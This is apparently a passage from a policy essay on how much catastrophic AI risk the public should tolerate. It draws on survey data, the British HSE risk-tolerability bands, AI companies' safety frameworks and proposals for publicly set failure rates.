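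2. Surveys show what level they have decided on.
3. AI development now exceeds that level.
4. So governments should slow or regulate AI until it complies.

### From consent to a limit

The claim about exposure resembles the medical rule that a patient can refuse an operation however good the surgeon's statistics are. But a patient's refusal affects only her. Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe, so if each person had a veto, the most cautious person would set the limit for everyone. Majority rule avoids this, but it doesn't have everyone's consent, because the minority has to live with a risk it rejected or go without a benefit it wanted.

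People can still claim a say in the decision. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Peter Slattery of the research group MIT FutureTech says that the public bears most of the harm from AI but has little power to reduce it. That is a good reason to listen to the public, and not only in Australia. Someone in Nairobi would face the same catastrophe, and patients waiting for a cure have a stake in the benefits.

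The claim that surveys reveal the public's limit is the weakest of the four. If the 94% who wanted AI to be as safe as flying meant a passenger's risk, their limit is 1 in 30 million per flight. Yet about half of the same sample didn't refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for large benefits, and 1% is 300,000 times that limit. The two figures have different units, but a government that wanted a single number would have to choose between them without guidance from the respondents. SARA is better evidence of the direction people want policy to take. Noetel reports that 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much.

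Judging whether AI exceeds the public's limit still requires experts' forecasts. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, told the University of Queensland that risks as high as those in the survey of 272 experts would be intolerable in aviation and nuclear power. He is surely right if the experts had a million deaths in mind, but they could also have been thinking of $100 billion in losses.

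The conclusion also assumes that slowing or regulating AI would make people safer. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive to its own decision-making, warns that cutting one risk can raise another. A ban on one solvent, for instance, may push factories towards a more hazardous one. Similarly, slowing careful AI developers could leave the work to reckless ones.

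### Economists, experts and elected governments

Some economists would set aside the public's stated limit and ask what each safety measure achieves for its cost. Suppose a rule on AI costs £100 million for every death it prevents, while safer roads would prevent a death for £1 million. Spending £100 million on roads instead of the rule would save a hundred people rather than one, and a death on the road is as great a loss as a death caused by AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, also worries about the cost of rules, and thinks that regulation specific to AI should be a "last resort".

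This is a strong argument for comparing costs, but it doesn't remove the need for public answers. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. It took that figure from the appraisal of road schemes, and British officials had based it on surveys of what people would pay for safer roads. HSE also objects that cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk, so large enough benefits could justify exposing a few people to almost certain death. For AI, the results also vary too much to settle the matter, since Growiec and Prettner's limit on extinction risk changes enormously with the value they put on extra wealth.

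Others would leave the decision to experts, because following the public's answers would misdirect safety spending. A regulator who followed Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents would spend heavily on ski slopes and almost nothing on handguns, which kill far more people. British experts used to settle such questions largely among themselves. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), many of them thought risk figures were too difficult for the public, and some thought discussing the figures only provoked objections to things that didn't really bother people.

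Knowing how large a risk is doesn't make someone an expert on whether it is worth taking. Two British cases show how hard it can be to tell whether public concern reflects a mistake or a value. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though few people had died in such activities and Britain normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives. An expert could fairly call that a poor use of money. But the Health and Safety Executive also acted on domestic gas, which killed only about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering tenants, who were often young. People were right to object to who bore that risk and why, even though it was small on average.

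A third group would let elected bodies decide and treat surveys as one source of information. Unlike a survey respondent, a legislature can weigh AI against hospitals and housing, question experts, compensate people who lose out, and answer to voters for the result. HSE took this view of nuclear power in 1992, when it wrote that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits against the risks.

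Legislatures can fail too, especially when companies lobby hard and few people vote on the issue. No legislature represents everyone an AI catastrophe could kill, and future generations have no vote. Surveys can show when a government has drifted from its voters, and SARA's 74% is some evidence that this has happened in Australia. Relying on legislatures still fits the evidence best of the three alternatives, because it uses surveys to learn the direction of public opinion and doesn't depend on them for a number.

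### The British bands

British regulators have tried for almost forty years to quantify how much risk the public will tolerate. The work began with an inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, wrote in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable.

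HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are content to leave it as it is, while those who tolerate it put up with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under control and reduce it where possible. Risks therefore fall into three bands, depending on whether people accept them, only tolerate them, or do neither.

| Band | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What HSE expects |
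|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a practicable improvement is available |

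"Reasonably practicable" means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a chemical plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death each year. Halving the risk would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, which is worth £10,000 at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented. The company would probably have to pay £15,000 a year to do it, but not £1 million.

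HSE based these figures on risks people already faced, not on a survey. It chose 1 in 1,000 because that was roughly the highest risk that large groups of British workers, such as coalface miners and roofworkers, ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. It then reasoned that the public should face no more than a tenth of that from any large plant, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was about the risk of being electrocuted at home, a risk that doesn't make people change their behaviour.

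This is close to Starr's method and has the same flaw, because roofworkers who need the wages haven't necessarily agreed to the danger. But HSE published its reasoning, invited comments and revised the document after another public inquiry, so people could at least dispute the numbers. Michael Barnes, who led that inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general.

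The limits also "rarely bite", according to HSE, because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, the risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000. Most of the pressure for safety comes from the duty to keep reducing risk within the tolerable band. The bands are still in use, and in 2025 HSE was republishing them online with no intention of changing the principles.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

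A limit on individual risk can miss a disaster. Imagine a plant near a town of 100,000 people, with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 of them. Each resident's risk is

1/5,000 × 50/100,000 = 1 in 10 million a year

which is well inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE therefore has a separate rule for a single major industrial site. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

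That number reflects political judgment as much as engineering. HSE studied the refineries and chemical stores on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, and safety improvements there cut the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE used their judgment as a guide for other sites, though it warns that the rule may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

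For nuclear power, HSE first considered the combined risk from all reactors, since any one of them could cause a disaster. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be only just tolerable. In 1992 it chose to limit the risk at each plant instead, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and proposals for new stations would come one at a time. AI developers also release their models one at a time, and limiting the risk from each model likewise sets no limit on the total.

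### Applying the bands to AI

The table puts some of the estimates from earlier sections into the British bands for the public. Each AI figure is an average over 75 years.

| Source of risk | Yearly risk of death | Band |
|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1 in 13,500 | Tolerable |
| AI, experts in the same tournament | 1 in 1,900 | Unacceptable |
| SARA's 5%, if a catastrophe kills everyone | 1 in 1,500 | Unacceptable |
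| SARA's 0.5%, if a catastrophe kills everyone | 1 in 15,000 | Tolerable |
| Ten flights a year, by Noetel's figure | 1 in 3 million | Broadly acceptable |

AI's risk is above the British limit by one group's forecasts and below it by the other's. The limit allows 300 times the risk of taking ten flights a year, so it is far looser than the standard that 94% of Australians apparently wanted. Even after SARA's ten-year delay, AI would be in the band where companies must keep reducing the risk.

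The result is clearer under HSE's rule for large accidents. The superforecasters' 2.13% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 1 in 3,500 a year. That is too high under the rule even for an accident that kills 50 people, and the catastrophe would kill at least 800 million. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be one such catastrophe in 80 billion years. HSE never meant its rule to apply to disasters this large, and no evidence could show that AI met that limit.

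### The limits AI companies set for themselves

Companies that build advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, with 22%. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI 13%, and almost all the others below 10%.

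Some companies describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But no company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing thousands of people would be safe enough to release.

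Stelling and colleagues also found that no company documented a process for choosing its risk tolerance, and almost none described seeking outside advice or public input. They judged only what the frameworks contained, so a company with good private practices could score badly. They did the assessment at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

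The law may give companies a reason to stay vague about how much risk they will tolerate. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the framework the developer wrote, so one that states a tolerance could be fined for exceeding it.

### A failure rate set in public

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes taking this decision away from developers. A public authority would first set the highest failure rate a system may have and the conditions in which that rate applies. Before release, the developer would then have to show with a statistical test that the system stays within that limit. Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, who devised the scheme, compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some deaths in return for mobility. They want public deliberation before the authority decides, but don't specify how it should work. A deliberative poll would be one option.

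One example is a car's emergency braking system held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The authority would divide that allowance among causes of failure such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer would randomly alter images of pedestrians and measure how close the system came to failing to detect someone. Combining the scores would give an upper bound on the system's failure rate.

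Passing that test would be very hard. With the formula Levy and Perl use to combine the scores, showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes at least

ln(100) ÷ (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 billion billion images

A computer checking a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to check as many as the formula requires, though Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative. Counting failures directly would require about 4.6 billion images with no failures. That is feasible, but someone would still have to convert failures per image into failures per hour.

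The method is even less suited to AI catastrophes. It covers accidental errors under known conditions, not deliberate misuse or unforeseen situations. Its statistical assumptions often fail for language models, even when the input changes by only a few typing errors. The first step could still be useful, because it would require an authority to state publicly how much risk it would accept.

### What to require when nobody can measure the risk

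Applying a numerical limit on risk requires a reliable measurement of that risk. Without one, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers can't release anything if they must show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in a million. If the government must instead show that the risk is above that level, it can't block any release.

Another option for regulators is to limit something measurable that is linked to the harm. HSE often can't say how likely a chemical is to give a worker cancer or asthma, so it limits the concentration in the air. Developers could accept similar limits on how often users get past a model's safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found hardly any measurable thresholds of this kind. The value of such a limit depends on the evidence connecting what it measures to the harm, and that evidence is much weaker for AI than for most chemicals.

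Regulators can also require good practice whatever the estimated risk. British factories must put guards on dangerous machines even if workers are near them for only a few minutes a day. For new hazards, HSE borrows the precautions used for similar ones, and demands stricter measures when the uncertainty is greater or the harm would be irreversible. The testing, audits and incident reports that Noetel wants for AI are such requirements. Developers can comply without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, though compliance wouldn't show that the probability was low.

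As a last resort, HSE considers a ban when a risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any precaution would work. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, on these grounds in 1967. HSE will also consider a ban if the public can't be reassured, even when experts think the precautions are adequate, but it says both situations are rare. In a poll, 82% of American voters supported a similar test of control, saying that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. A government could apply this test without deciding whether the risk is 2% or 12%, but it would have to decide what counts as showing control.
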